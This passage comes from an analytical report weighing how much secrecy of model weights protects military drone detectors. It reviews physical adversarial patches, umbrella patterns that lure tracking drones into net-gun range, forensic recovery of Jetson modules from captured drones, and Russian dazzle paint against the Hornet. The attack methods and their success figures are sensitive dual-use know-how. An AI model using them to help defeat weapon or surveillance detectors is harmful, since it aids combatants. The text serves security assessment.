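For an enemy without access to the model, the unpredictability of transfer attacks matters more to a single crew than to an army. If each of 50 tanks carried a different pattern with a 20% chance of working, about ten would escape detection. If all 50 carried the same pattern, nearly all or nearly none would escape. A commander who can accept some losses might still find the paint worth its cost.

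The vendor has a similar problem. Suppose the drone's detector withstands attacks from ten surrogates. The vendor chose those surrogates, so they are not a random sample of what an enemy might use. Even if they were, the attacks' true success rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, because ten failures in a row would happen one time in twenty at that rate (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### Printed patches seen from the air

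In the physical world, an attack can fail even if the attacker has the weights. Zhang and colleagues had full knowledge of the three detectors in their Jeep trial, so secrecy did not cause the attack's failures. They filmed the Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), with patches on the vehicle and on the ground along its route. Even without patches, one detector often misclassified the Jeep as a building, though all three located it in most frames. At 100 feet, the patches made the detectors report the Jeep as two separate objects. That would make a vehicle count wrong, but a strike drone that steered towards either detected object would still fly towards the Jeep.

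Above that height, the camera could not resolve the patches. Simple geometry gives the number of pixels across a patch that faces the camera:

pixels across the patch = N × s / (2 × d × tan(φ/2))

Here N is the number of pixels across the frame, s the width of the patch, d the distance and φ the camera's angle of view. With a 1.2-metre patch and a camera that has 1,920 pixels across a 70-degree view, the patch spans 55 pixels at 30 metres, 27 at 60 metres and 14 at 120 metres. More pixels across the frame or a wider patch extends the range in proportion.

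The range limit is a serious obstacle to hiding from surveillance aircraft, the case that interested the RAND team. They estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at such distances, which is too large for a moving vehicle. A strike drone flies towards the patch until its camera can resolve it, but that may happen too late for the patch to help. A drone travelling at 20 metres a second covers the last 30 metres in 1.5 seconds, and by the time it is that close, its tracker may have followed the vehicle for some time.

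Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies, partly because an enemy often has cheaper options. In one simulation, adding the echo of a foot-wide metal corner reflector to the centre of each vehicle in radar images cut the detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random had no measurable effect, and retraining on images with reflectors restored the score to 56%. Placing the reflectors required no knowledge of the model, so keeping its weights secret would not have helped.

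In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) report patches that worked from higher up. They too assumed that the attacker had the model's weights. The model was YOLOv3, an older detector that they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars. One patch was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof. Another was a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid on the ground around the car. They filmed from a building at a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres.

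| Placement | Precision on altered images | Precision with a random pattern instead | Confidence remaining after printing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 56.2% | – | 100% |
| Roof | 6.0% | 20.0% | 20–34% from 40 m; 21–75% from 60 m |
| Strips around the car | 7.5% | 27.3% | 43% and 75% from 40 m |

The last column compares, with and without the printed patch, the detector's average confidence that the car was an object. It does not give the share of frames in which the detector missed the car. The caption to these physical results cites an earlier study by Du and colleagues (2022), so the two papers should probably not count as independent evidence.

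The strips lost much of their effect when printed. Woo and Lee suggest that they work by changing the car's surroundings, so a small error in placement or a change of viewpoint spoils them, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. Sunlight may also have weakened the attacks. From 60 metres, a roof patch in shade cut the detector's confidence to 21% of its original level, while patches in sun cut it to 51% and 75%. But the cars also differed, and from 40 metres sunlight made no consistent difference.

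On altered images, the optimised roof patch lowered precision by about 50 percentage points, and a random pattern of the same size lowered it by 36. The random pattern matters most for the question of secrecy, because an enemy who knew nothing about the model could have obtained most of that loss by covering the roof with one. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the optimised pattern. Their confidence measure supports them better, since the optimised patch reduced it by 73% and the random one by 29%. They do not report a flight with a random pattern, so the comparison may not hold for printed patches.

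The two measures also give conflicting results for simulated weather. Woo and Lee conclude that adding rain, fog and snow while designing a patch weakens it, because the detector's confidence then falls less. Yet these patches lowered precision slightly further, to 4.1% on the roof and 4.9% for the strips. If a contract specifies the attack but not the measure, the parties could dispute the result.

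### An umbrella against tracking drones

The physical tests that most closely resemble an attack by an enemy without access to the model used consumer drones. In *FlyTrap*, a paper for the February 2026 NDSS security symposium, Xie, Fakih and colleagues attacked drones that follow a person. The user selects the person in one frame, and a neural network called a tracker draws a box around that person in each later frame. The drone keeps its distance by keeping the box the same size. If the box shrinks, the control software treats the person as having moved away and flies the drone closer.

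The team printed patterns on umbrellas that make the tracker lock onto a small part of the umbrella instead of the whole person. When the tracker's bounding box shrinks to half its width, the drone moves in to about half its original distance. A basic pattern shrinks the box once, while a progressive pattern has a nested design that keeps shrinking it as the drone approaches and the camera resolves finer detail.

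They designed patterns for four open-source trackers with full access to the weights, then tried each pattern on the other three trackers. The scores below come from recorded video. Each score averages the success rate over many definitions of success, some very strict, so a moderate score can still mean a large effect in flight.

| Image on the umbrella | Score on the tracker it was made for | Score on the other trackers |
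|---|---|---|
| Basic pattern | 33.9% | 13.1% |
| Progressive pattern | 53.6% | 4.0% |

The pattern that made better use of the known model transferred worse. An ordinary photograph of a tracked person, printed on the umbrella, averaged 36.0% across the same trackers, and making it required no knowledge of their weights. The photograph's score fell to 12.6% with a new person in a new place. Still, if an attacker knows what the drone is following, a decoy could be a better choice than a transferred pattern.

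For the physical white-box test, the team built its own drone. For safety, an operator carried it forward along the ground instead of flying it, and stopped when the tracker's box had returned to its original size. From seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, every pattern brought the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun. Several starting points were already within that range, so it is more informative to look at which patterns brought the drone to within half a metre. The progressive patterns did so every time on both trackers for which the team had printed them, and the basic patterns never did.

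Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones whose trackers they had not seen, ten times each.

| Drone | Starting distance | Result in ten flights |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 9 m six times and within 6 m three times; never crashed |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | Crashed six times |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | Crashed eight times |

Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, but they show that a printed object can divert a drone even if the attacker has never had its model weights. The team also shot down a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun after drawing it closer, so an attacker who began with no access could capture the drone.

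Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. It carried a basic pattern designed for MixFormer, a tracker built on the transformer architecture, and the pattern looks somewhat like a standing person. Any tracker that has learned to follow people might respond to that shape, so the attack may have worked as much because of the resemblance as because of weaknesses the models share. The same pattern had averaged only 18.2% on the other open trackers. A vendor who reported that score as the danger from a black-box attacker would have given little warning that the pattern would work on commercial drones in flight.

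The umbrella also has physical limits. The team designed it using footage shot from less than 20 metres away. It worked well up to that distance and perhaps had some effect at 30 or 40 metres. The design allowed for aiming errors of up to 5 degrees in either direction. Against the commercial drones, it worked better when the holder crouched so that the umbrella covered their whole body. A tank crew would have to cover a much larger area and could not turn the pattern towards each drone.

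### Separating an unknown model from a bad print

A failed attack supports the vendor's case for secrecy only if the attacker would have succeeded with the weights. Many of the failures in the physical tests had causes other than the attacker's lack of access to the weights.

| What failed | Did the attacker have the weights? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Patches on a Jeep above about 100 ft | Yes | The camera could not resolve the pattern |
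| Printed strips around a car | Yes | Placement and angle of view |
| Roof patches in sun, seen from 60 m | Yes | Light, or differences between the cars |
| Progressive umbrella patterns on other open trackers, in video | No | The unknown model |
| All but one umbrella on commercial drones | No | The unknown model, or other software on the drone |

A vendor cannot cite the Jeep trial as evidence that secrecy works, because the success rate above 100 feet would be just as low for an enemy who had read the weights out of a captured drone and used the same patch against the same camera.

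Physical limits could also make secrecy matter less. Suppose an attack on altered images succeeds 90% of the time when the attacker has the model's weights and 20% without them, and that printing, light and angle spoil half of the successes in each case. The gap shrinks from 70 percentage points to 35, and a drone might pass both tests. But printing may not affect the two cases equally, because designing a pattern to survive changes of angle and scale can also help it transfer. That may be one reason CW-EOT did better than AutoAttack on unseen deepfake detectors.

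To settle this, testers would need to try the same printed object against two drones in flight, at the same distances and in the same light. The object's designers would have used the model weights of one drone but never seen those of the other. The umbrella tests come closest, but they compared a drone carried along the ground with different drones in the air.

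## What has been recovered from captured drones that carry AI?

To mount a white-box attack on the ministry's drone, an enemy would have to capture one or steal from its developer, and then read the weights. The war in Ukraine has left many wrecked drones on the ground, some with computers that can run neural networks.

If investigators can identify the computer chip in a wreck, they know that the weapon could have run a neural network. If they can read its storage, they may also find the maps, code, class list and weights, but not necessarily all of them. Most public reports from Ukraine cover only the chip. The best-documented exception is a Russian drone that killed three people in the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

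### The Molniya strike in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing attack drone that Russia mass-produces from plywood, aluminium tubing and foam. 24 Канал's *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* (2026) says that on July 1, 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Molniya without a control antenna had been used in an attack on a Ukrainian site. He asked people to report any drones or parts they found. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes the recovered drone as holding only a camera and an onboard computer. On July 3, Beskrestnov warned that Russia was using this version in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia and that drone detectors no longer gave protection.

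Three days later, operators sent a Molniya towards a gas station in the city. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that onboard software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, chose the final aim point. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

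The New York Times published an investigation of the strike on August 24, based on interviews with Ukrainian air defence officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives their reasons for thinking the drones chose their own targets. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and they contained the Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the US company Nvidia for robots and machine vision. The missing antennas alone would not prove that the drones chose their targets, because a drone can fly to preprogrammed coordinates without one. But DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out that a drone that did only that would have no use for a Jetson.

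### What the investigators could read

Ukrainian officials said that the Jetson was unencrypted and that their experts could view the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and examine the code, which showed what kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack. BlackSeaNews' *Мини-компьютер Nvidia обнаружили в самонаводящихся российских дронах* (2026) adds that gas stations were among those targets. The Times sent photographs of the hardware to Nvidia, which confirmed that they showed a Jetson Orin, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The public evidence for what was stored on the device comes only from Ukrainian officials.

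It is also unclear which drones the readable files came from. Meduza describes an unencrypted computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while Tom's Hardware refers to several modules, some from the attack and some from test drones that had stayed intact. Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026) says that Ukraine's domestic intelligence service showed reporters two guidance systems with damaged but recognisable Jetson parts. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. Files from duds would show only that software can be recovered from an unexploded drone, whereas files from the drone that exploded would show that storage can also survive the explosion.

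None of these six accounts of the Times investigation mentions weights, so whether Ukraine recovered them is unknown.

Investigators could probably have recovered the network's weights. A program on a Jetson normally loads its network from a file, often on the same drive as the code, and an investigator who can copy one unencrypted file can usually copy the others. But damage might have destroyed part of the drive, and a class list of a few lines can survive when a weights file of many megabytes does not. Even an intact weights file might have been awkward to use. Developers often compile a network into a form tuned to Nvidia's chips, which contains the weights but rearranges them and may round them to fewer digits. Anyone with the right software can run such a file on a matching module, but computing gradients from it would take further reverse engineering.

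Just running the model would give the investigators as much as device access does. They would not need the captured computer to work, because the Jetson is a commercial product that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Russian buyers can find it on resale markets. Ukraine can presumably buy one more easily. If the files survive, an attacker can copy them to a new module and test the model on as many images as they like. A vendor who puts a detector on standard commercial hardware should therefore not count on a crash to keep the enemy from using the model.

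The files that Ukraine did describe are useful even without the weights. If a city knows that a drone looks for propane tanks, it can cover them, move them or set out decoys. The code may also show how the software prepares each image and how confident the model must be before the drone attacks, and it may name the architecture. Knowing the architecture would help an enemy choose a surrogate, as it did with the deepfake detectors. DroneXL quotes Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, who described the Molniya as a preprogrammed tool trained in simulation. If he is right, an enemy could simulate similar training images without Russia's.

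The case also gives a rough idea of how quickly investigators can read a new drone's software. Ukraine says that Russia began testing the self-targeting Molniya in May 2026. By August 24, less than four months later, Ukrainian investigators had read the software and told a newspaper about it. They may have read it much earlier.

### The same module in other Russian weapons

Ukraine had already reported finding the Jetson Orin in three other types of Russian weapon. DroneXL points out that finding the chip proves only that the hardware was there, while readable code is evidence of what the hardware was doing.

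| Weapon | Hardware that Ukraine reported | What the public accounts say about its software |
|---|---|---|
| V2U attack drone | Jetson Orin on a Chinese board, one GPS module, mobile-network modem | Investigators assume that it compares camera images with stored terrain photographs |
| Shahed MS001, a modified long-range attack drone | Jetson Orin | A Ukrainian general describes how it behaves |
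| S-71M Monochrome cruise missile | Jetson Orin | The module "may indicate" the use of AI |
| Molniya attack drone | Jetson Orin, camera, no control antenna | Investigators read terrain images and code; no account mentions weights |

A list of the V2U's parts leaves much about the drone to guesswork. Ukrainian military intelligence examined the drone in 2025 and said it could search for and select targets by itself. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025) reports that a pilot could also fly it by video over a mobile-phone connection. According to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, its modem used a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. The investigators inferred from the single GPS module that the drone did not depend on satellite navigation, and presumed that it navigated by camera instead. Neither account reports that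 anyone read its storage.

A second CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reaches a different view of the same drone. It cites Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us that found no communication parts for operator control, and notes that the drones have behaved autonomously in combat, for example by selecting targets independently and flying in coordinated groups. It concludes that the V2U is probably fully autonomous. The two studies may be describing different versions, as DroneXL reports that on some V2U flights a person chose the objective and the software handled only the last stretch. An enemy who captured one V2U could therefore be wrong about what the next one carries, as could anyone who captured a weapon whose maker changes it often.

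The claims about the Shahed go furthest beyond the evidence. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, Major General Vladyslav Klochkov says that the MS001 identifies targets, selects the most valuable one and strikes without external commands. Examining the chip could not confirm this. Litnarovych (2025), in *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone*, reports that in June 2025 Beskrestnov photographed the wreckage of a modified Shahed with a Jetson Orin. The drone also carried a radio modem through which an operator could steer it from up to 150 kilometres away. If the two drones were of the same type, the modem fits poorly with the general's description.

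Ukrainian military intelligence was more careful about the Monochrome, a missile that Russia launches from aircraft. In its announcement of August 12, 2026 (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, *War&Sanctions*, 2026), the agency identified the module but said only that the missile may use AI. BlackSeaNews describes a missile that circles over an area and picks its own targets, but the agency's announcement does not mention this.

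A drone's parts can sometimes rule out onboard AI, but they are weaker evidence that it is present. CSIS reports that Ukrainian specialists who examined Russia's Orion reconnaissance drones found no computer of the kind that advanced onboard AI usually needs, although the manufacturer had promoted its AI for years.

CSIS learned more about the Lancet, another Russian weapon, from an interview than from any wreck. A Lancet operator described an AI feature called "Ira" that takes over during the final approach. CSIS found a similar name, IRRA, in descriptions of the manufacturer's civilian drones and inferred that the military and civilian products share a software architecture. If that is right, an enemy might learn about the Lancet's model by acquiring a civilian drone. The weights could still differ, because the manufacturer appears to have retrained the Lancet's networks on larger sets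 of images.

CSIS also counted 705 components relevant to AI in Russian unmanned systems, including processors, memory and sensors. US firms made about 69% of the memory hardware and 57% of the processors. The count shows that investigators regularly recover the parts that would store and run a model, but not how many of those parts still held readable data or how many drones they came from.

### An American underwater drone in Iranian hands

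On September 8, 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had captured a US underwater drone near the Strait of Hormuz. It was a Dive-LD, a three-ton, torpedo-shaped vehicle about 19 feet (6 metres) long, which the US company Anduril makes for missions lasting several weeks. According to *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’* (Vincent, 2026), Captain Tim Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, said the drone was an older model that had broken down while surveying the area and had been dead in the water for more than a day. He said it had "neither collected sensitive data nor carried any classified sonar or radar equipment".

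Hawkins's statement covers the drone's sensors and the data it had collected, but not its software. Vincent does not report whether the drone carried a neural network, whether it encrypted its storage or whether the crew could erase that storage remotely. The absence of classified equipment does not settle whether the drone held weights useful to an enemy, because even an unclassified detector could help an enemy hide mines from the next vehicle that runs the same model.

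Tom's Hardware's *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* cites analysts who thought the drone unlikely to give Iran a decisive military advantage. Iran's embassy in Ghana joked that the drone was still blinking when the Guards pulled it out, which is poor evidence of its condition. Still, a drone that had drifted with a fault, without an explosion, could well have arrived with its electronics intact.

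Iran had captured a more secret American aircraft, the RQ-170 Sentinel stealth reconnaissance drone, in December 2011. Iranian television showed it looking largely undamaged. Iran claimed to have taken control of it electronically, while US officials blamed a malfunction. In 2013 Iran broadcast footage that it said came from the drone's memory, and in 2014 it displayed what it called a copy of the aircraft. Iran had an interest in exaggerating these claims, which concerned recorded data and the airframe, not a neural network. The case mainly shows that an enemy can obtain even a closely guarded drone nearly intact and may study it for years.

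### How an enemy comes to hold a drone

The condition of a captured drone's electronics depends heavily on how the drone was lost. Some of the conditions below come from the cases above, and the rest are estimates of what each kind of loss would do to a circuit board.

| Route to capture | Likely state of the electronics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The warhead fails to explode | Largely intact | Several AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia |
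| The drone crashes and explodes | Damaged, though parts can remain recognisable | The Molniya of July 6 |
| Air defences shoot it down | Anything from fragments to a nearly whole drone | The modified Shahed of June 2025 |
| Jamming cuts its link or navigation | Depends on how hard it lands | Many Russian drones in 2024 |
| It breaks down away from its crew | Often intact | The Dive-LD and, by the US account, the RQ-170 |
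| The enemy overruns a position or depot | Undamaged, perhaps with control stations and access codes | None of the cases above |

A strike drone that works as intended destroys much of the evidence when its warhead goes off. A reconnaissance drone has no warhead, so a crash may leave more of it. Stored or abandoned drones would be most useful to an enemy, because they haven't crashed or exploded and may be found with the equipment that loads their software.

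An autonomous drone with no radio link can't be brought down by jamming that link, but it can still be captured in other ways. If its software steers badly, it can crash where the enemy can recover it. The July 6 Molniya crashed because it failed to get round a building. The risk is probably greatest while a force is still testing its software in combat. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands air defence in Zaporizhzhia, told the Times that the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes so that they could correct them. Each mistake that brings a drone down behind Ukrainian lines gives Ukraine a chance to recover it.

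Finding a drone's computer module does not always mean finding its files. Some versions of the Jetson Orin have no permanent storage of their own and keep their files on a separate drive, so investigators could find the module without the drive, or the drive without the module. The module's working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes. Permanent storage keeps its data, and an enemy may still be able to read data from a broken circuit board, because a specialist can sometimes remove a memory chip and read it directly, a technique called chip-off recovery. Baibussinov, Abitova and Yesbergenov combined this technique with other forensic methods in research on 43 drone storage devices, from memory cards to solid-state drives.

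### How often drones and their electronics are recovered

The only loss rate in these sources comes from an Associated Press analysis of Ukrainian military briefings in 2024. ABC News' *Operation False Target* reports that most Russian drones crashed, were shot down by air defences or went off course because of jamming, and that fewer than 6% hit a discernible target. Russia launched at least 1,889 drones in October 2024. At the same rate, more than 1,770 of them would have failed to hit a discernible target.

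That number includes drones that Ukraine did not recover, since some exploded in the air and others may have flown out of the country or come down where nobody found them. Russia mixed decoys with its armed drones, and many of the aircraft probably carried no neural network. The figures are also for long-range attacks on a country with extensive air defences. Short-range drones near the front fail for other reasons and fall on ground that either side may be unable to reach.

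United24 Media's *Secret note in downed Shahed drone reveals Russia's new Telegram control tactics*, citing The Economist, describes a covert laboratory in Kyiv where engineers take apart every drone that crashes on Ukrainian soil. "Every" is surely an exaggeration given how many drones crash, but with a permanent laboratory in place, a drone with readable storage is likely to reach someone who can read it.

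None of these sources gives a rate of intact recovery, or of recovery with readable storage, so a buyer who knows only the loss rate cannot calculate the chance that a particular model will leak. But if all the drones carry the same weights, an enemy needs only one readable copy. If one in a thousand of the 1,770 drones had held readable storage, Ukraine would have obtained about two copies in a month.

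### From recovered files to a working attack

None of these accounts shows anyone in Ukraine or Iran using recovered weights to design an adversarial example. The vendor can fairly point this out, but the lack of a reported case is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

The people who take captured drones apart choose what to publish. Ukrainian military intelligence says it releases component lists to help identify foreign technology and tighten sanctions, which requires naming chip makers but not disclosing the contents of files. Announcing a successful attack on a Russian detector would also warn Russia to replace it. When Beskrestnov reported the Molniyas without antennas, he said his military colleagues would work out what to do about them without publicity.

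Ukraine may also have had little use for the weights. The printed patches described earlier worked at short range, and often badly, even when their designers had full access to the model. A net over the propane tanks might protect a gas station more cheaply than an optimised pattern, and it would not stop working when Russia retrained the drone's model. An armed force facing thousands of drones of many types would need a good reason to assign specialists to a single model.

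These cases give mixed evidence on the vendor's claim that the weights are secret. Nobody in them has publicly shown an attack built from captured weights. But if Ukrainian officials are right about the Molniya, an enemy has already read code and maps from a drone in service, and the weights may have been stored alongside them.

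## What has Russia done against the Hornet drone, before and after capturing one?

Russia also takes captured drones apart, including the Hornet, an American-made attack drone. Ukraine flies it against supply trucks far behind the front, and its onboard software recognises vehicles. Russian forces have painted trucks to confuse that software, a tactic that doesn't require access to it. A Russian drone designer now says engineers have also run a captured Hornet's computer in simulated flight.

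### How the Hornet finds a truck

*How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a France 24 article republished by Modern Ghana, describes the Hornet as a polystyrene aircraft with a two-metre wingspan that costs about $6,000. Perennial Autonomy, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes it. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan cites a defence source who said in September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting.

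*American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) gives the fullest public description of the drone, based on media reports and Russian studies of debris. The drone usually follows a road at a height of up to 200 metres, with one camera facing forward and one facing down. It combines satellite navigation with optical navigation, which tracks the drone's movement from images of the ground below. When the software detects vehicles, it shows the operator their types, and the operator picks one. The drone locks on from an average of 300 to 500 metres and can dive without a radio link. At 200 kilometres an hour, the dive takes five to nine seconds.

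Accounts differ on whether the drone needs an operator. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told France 24 that it can select a truck by itself after losing contact with its pilot. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence innovation platform, told the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes. Perennial Autonomy declined to tell France 24 how the Hornet is piloted. A source close to the company told Janes that it does not support fully autonomous target selection, but the source was discussing a smaller drone, the Bumblebee. The software may be capable of choosing a target even if Ukrainian units normally have a person do it. Who chooses the target affects how well camouflage works, because a person can recognise a painted truck that the software misses.

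Russia's usual defences work poorly against the Hornet. Truck-mounted jammers rarely stop the Hornet's dive, which needs no radio link, and many Russian drone detectors do not cover its frequencies. According to the Russian assessments that Shumlianskyi collected, roadside nets are also ineffective, but interceptor drones are among the best countermeasures.

### Zebra stripes

Photographs of Russian trucks with bold white markings began to appear in late May 2026. In *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) identified two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks: fairly straight zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls. Both covered most of the vehicle, including the wheels. A Russian blogger said the paint was meant to confuse the Hornet, according to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a France 24 article carried by Modern Ghana.

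Russia already had Hornet hardware by then. In May, Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* relayed a report that Russian forces had captured and dismantled one, but without the software that makes it work. The article does not explain how the software could be missing from a drone that has to run it in flight. The storage might have been damaged, erased or encrypted, or the report might mean only that Russia could not reproduce the software. Russian volunteers had also written a 100-page report on a downed Hornet, which identified processors from the US company Qualcomm.

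However, Russia could have thought of the stripes without taking a Hornet apart. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told RFE/RL that a detector learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels. For Russian vehicles, those would include forest-green paint and the "Z" symbol. Stripes remove or interrupt these features. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said they push the truck "out of distribution", meaning it no longer resembles the training images. The detector's confidence score for the truck might then fall below the threshold, and the operator would get no prompt.

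There is no sign that anyone optimised the stripes against a model. They are a physical attack by someone who has no access to the model and guesses that its training data included no striped trucks. Such an attack can work without the model's weights, as the random roof pattern in Woo and Lee's altered images did, though it may work less well on a real vehicle.

The camera may not resolve the stripes while the drone is searching. If it has 1,920 pixels across a 70-degree view, as assumed earlier for the printed patches, then at 400 metres an eight-metre truck seen from the side spans 27 pixels and a 30-centimetre stripe spans one. The stripes would blur together, and the truck would look unusually pale to the detector. At 100 metres a stripe would span four pixels, but the drone would probably have locked on by then. A narrower lens would resolve the stripes from farther away. If the paint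 is meant to prevent detection during the search, as Newdick assumes, the change of colour might matter more than the pattern.

### Why the paint may not work for long

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Ukraine can retrain the detector on thousands of images of striped trucks. Ukrainian drones that film the roads would supply some of those images, and developers could generate others by computer. Russia can then change the pattern, and Ukraine would have to retrain the detector again.

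Retraining could turn the stripes into a liability. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like these trucks, so Ukraine could train a drone to look for the pattern. But the researcher Branka Marijan told France 24 that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a similar logo on a civilian vehicle or a design printed on a building.

Russia might still gain from changing the paint often. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models had difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Russia had covered some of its bombers with tyres the year before. According to Newdick, Moore also observed that programmers could spend a lot of time adapting to one such trick and gain little once another appeared. But Russia would have to repaint every truck, while Ukraine could retrain one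 model and copy it to all its drones. Ukraine could also train the model on trucks with hundreds of random paint schemes, which might make it rely more on shape. Newdick says it is unclear, though, how hard an endless supply of patterns would be to overcome.

Several experts note that paint does little against thermal cameras, which detect heat. This limitation is probably minor against the Hornet for now, because Shumlianskyi describes two daytime cameras as its standard equipment and mentions only Russian reports of an experimental thermal one.

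### Has anyone measured the effect?

None of these reports gives a detection rate or a loss rate for striped trucks. De Cubber told RFE/RL that unfamiliar patterns would certainly affect a detector's performance, but he based this on how detectors learn, not on a test of the Hornet. Modern Ghana quotes a Russian blogger who doubted that the paint would have any effect on modern algorithms and said only combat would show whether it did. The Brave1 spokesman said that Ukraine was continuously adapting to new camouflage but declined to give specifics.

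Published strike videos cannot show whether the paint works, because Ukrainian units choose which ones to release. A Russian Telegram channel put the Hornet's success rate above 80%, but if that figure counts only attacks, it leaves out the paint's main effect, which is to keep the software from flagging a truck at all. A more useful measure is the share of trucks in view that the detector flags, compared between striped and plain trucks on the same roads and at similar distances.

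Ukraine could probably measure the effect of the stripes from recorded flights. If the detector normally flagged 80% of trucks and stripes reduced that to 60%, about 80 sightings each of striped and unstriped trucks would usually be enough to show the difference. With thousands of flights a month, Ukraine may already know the answer and have good reason not to publish it. Russia knows which of its trucks came back, but not how many of those were in a Hornet's view and went unflagged.

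### What Russia says it has learned from captured Hornets

In July, RuNews24's *Вскрытие «Хорнета» шокировало* (2026) reported that Russian electronic warfare had brought down a Hornet undamaged and that engineers had opened it. The site is a weak source, the headline is sensational, and the claim fits poorly with a statement made three weeks earlier and carried in Lenta.ru's *Стало известно об «игнорировании» американскими БПЛА российских средств РЭБ* (2026). Dmitry Kuzyakin, head of the Russian drone developer Center of Comprehensive Unmanned Solutions, had told the newspaper Izvestia that optical navigation let Hornets operate despite Russian jamming. Jamming might still have affected a Hornet that was relying on its radio link or satellite receiver at the time.

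Other evidence that Russia holds Hornet parts is stronger. *Гагин показал боевую часть беспилотника Hornet* (Казаков, 2026) reports that a guest on state television displayed what he called a Hornet warhead. Life.ru's *В американских дронах Hornet нашли смартфонные чипы* (2026) says that the onboard computer uses a common smartphone chip, which fits the volunteers' finding of Qualcomm processors. In December, Zvezda's *«Звезда» показала сбитый Hornet, ВСУ атакуют такими мирный транспорт* showed a Hornet that a machine-gun crew had shot down. Russia could therefore have obtained a working computer even if the July story is false.

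Kuzyakin told the state news agency RIA Novosti in October that the Hornet knows its starting point, direction and distance but not its coordinates, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). He said it flies to a road, turns along it and searches for the types of object in its database. He presented this as proof that the drone has no "smart AI", but a detector that searches for listed types can still be a neural network, with the same weaknesses. His description also doesn't show that he had read the software, because an observer could infer most of it from the drone's flights, and any detector of this kind has a list of object types.

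On December 6, 2026, Kuzyakin made a much larger claim to TASS, another state agency. Vesti.ru's *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (2026) quotes him as saying that engineers used neural-network hacking algorithms and simulated flight to put the Hornet's "brain" into a "cybernetic sleep". He said they made it fly missions and find and destroy targets in this state until they fully understood how it worked, and that they had also gained access to protocols and data libraries that Ukraine's forces used. Life.ru adds that his engineers want to apply lessons from the American developers' mistakes and achievements to Russian autonomous drones.

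Both reports repeat the TASS interview, so neither independently confirms the other. Vesti.ru belongs to the state broadcaster, and Life.ru discloses funding from a Russian ministry. Kuzyakin also has a commercial interest, since TASS's *Russia builds hibernation device letting drones go into pre-hit 'sleeper' mode* reports that his centre developed a hibernation device for the Joker family of first-person-view drones. Neither report includes technical evidence or a response from Ukraine, Perennial Autonomy or an independent analyst, and none of these parties seems to have publicly confirmed or denied the claim by the end of that day.

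The same day, the Russian commentator Yuri Knutov said that the hack would let Russia find the Hornet's frequencies, adjust its jammers and copy the machine vision. Lenta.ru describes all of these as future steps. Several of the frequency bands were already known, since Shumlianskyi had listed them in May, using Russian analyses.

### Device access or the weights?

Engineers can run a drone's computer in simulated flight by replacing its sensor inputs with computer-generated camera frames and matching motion readings. A simulator records the computer's steering commands, uses them to calculate where the drone would be a moment later, generates the next frame from there, and repeats the process. This doesn't require reading the weights, so if Kuzyakin's team worked this way, the part of his account about simulated flight describes access to the device.

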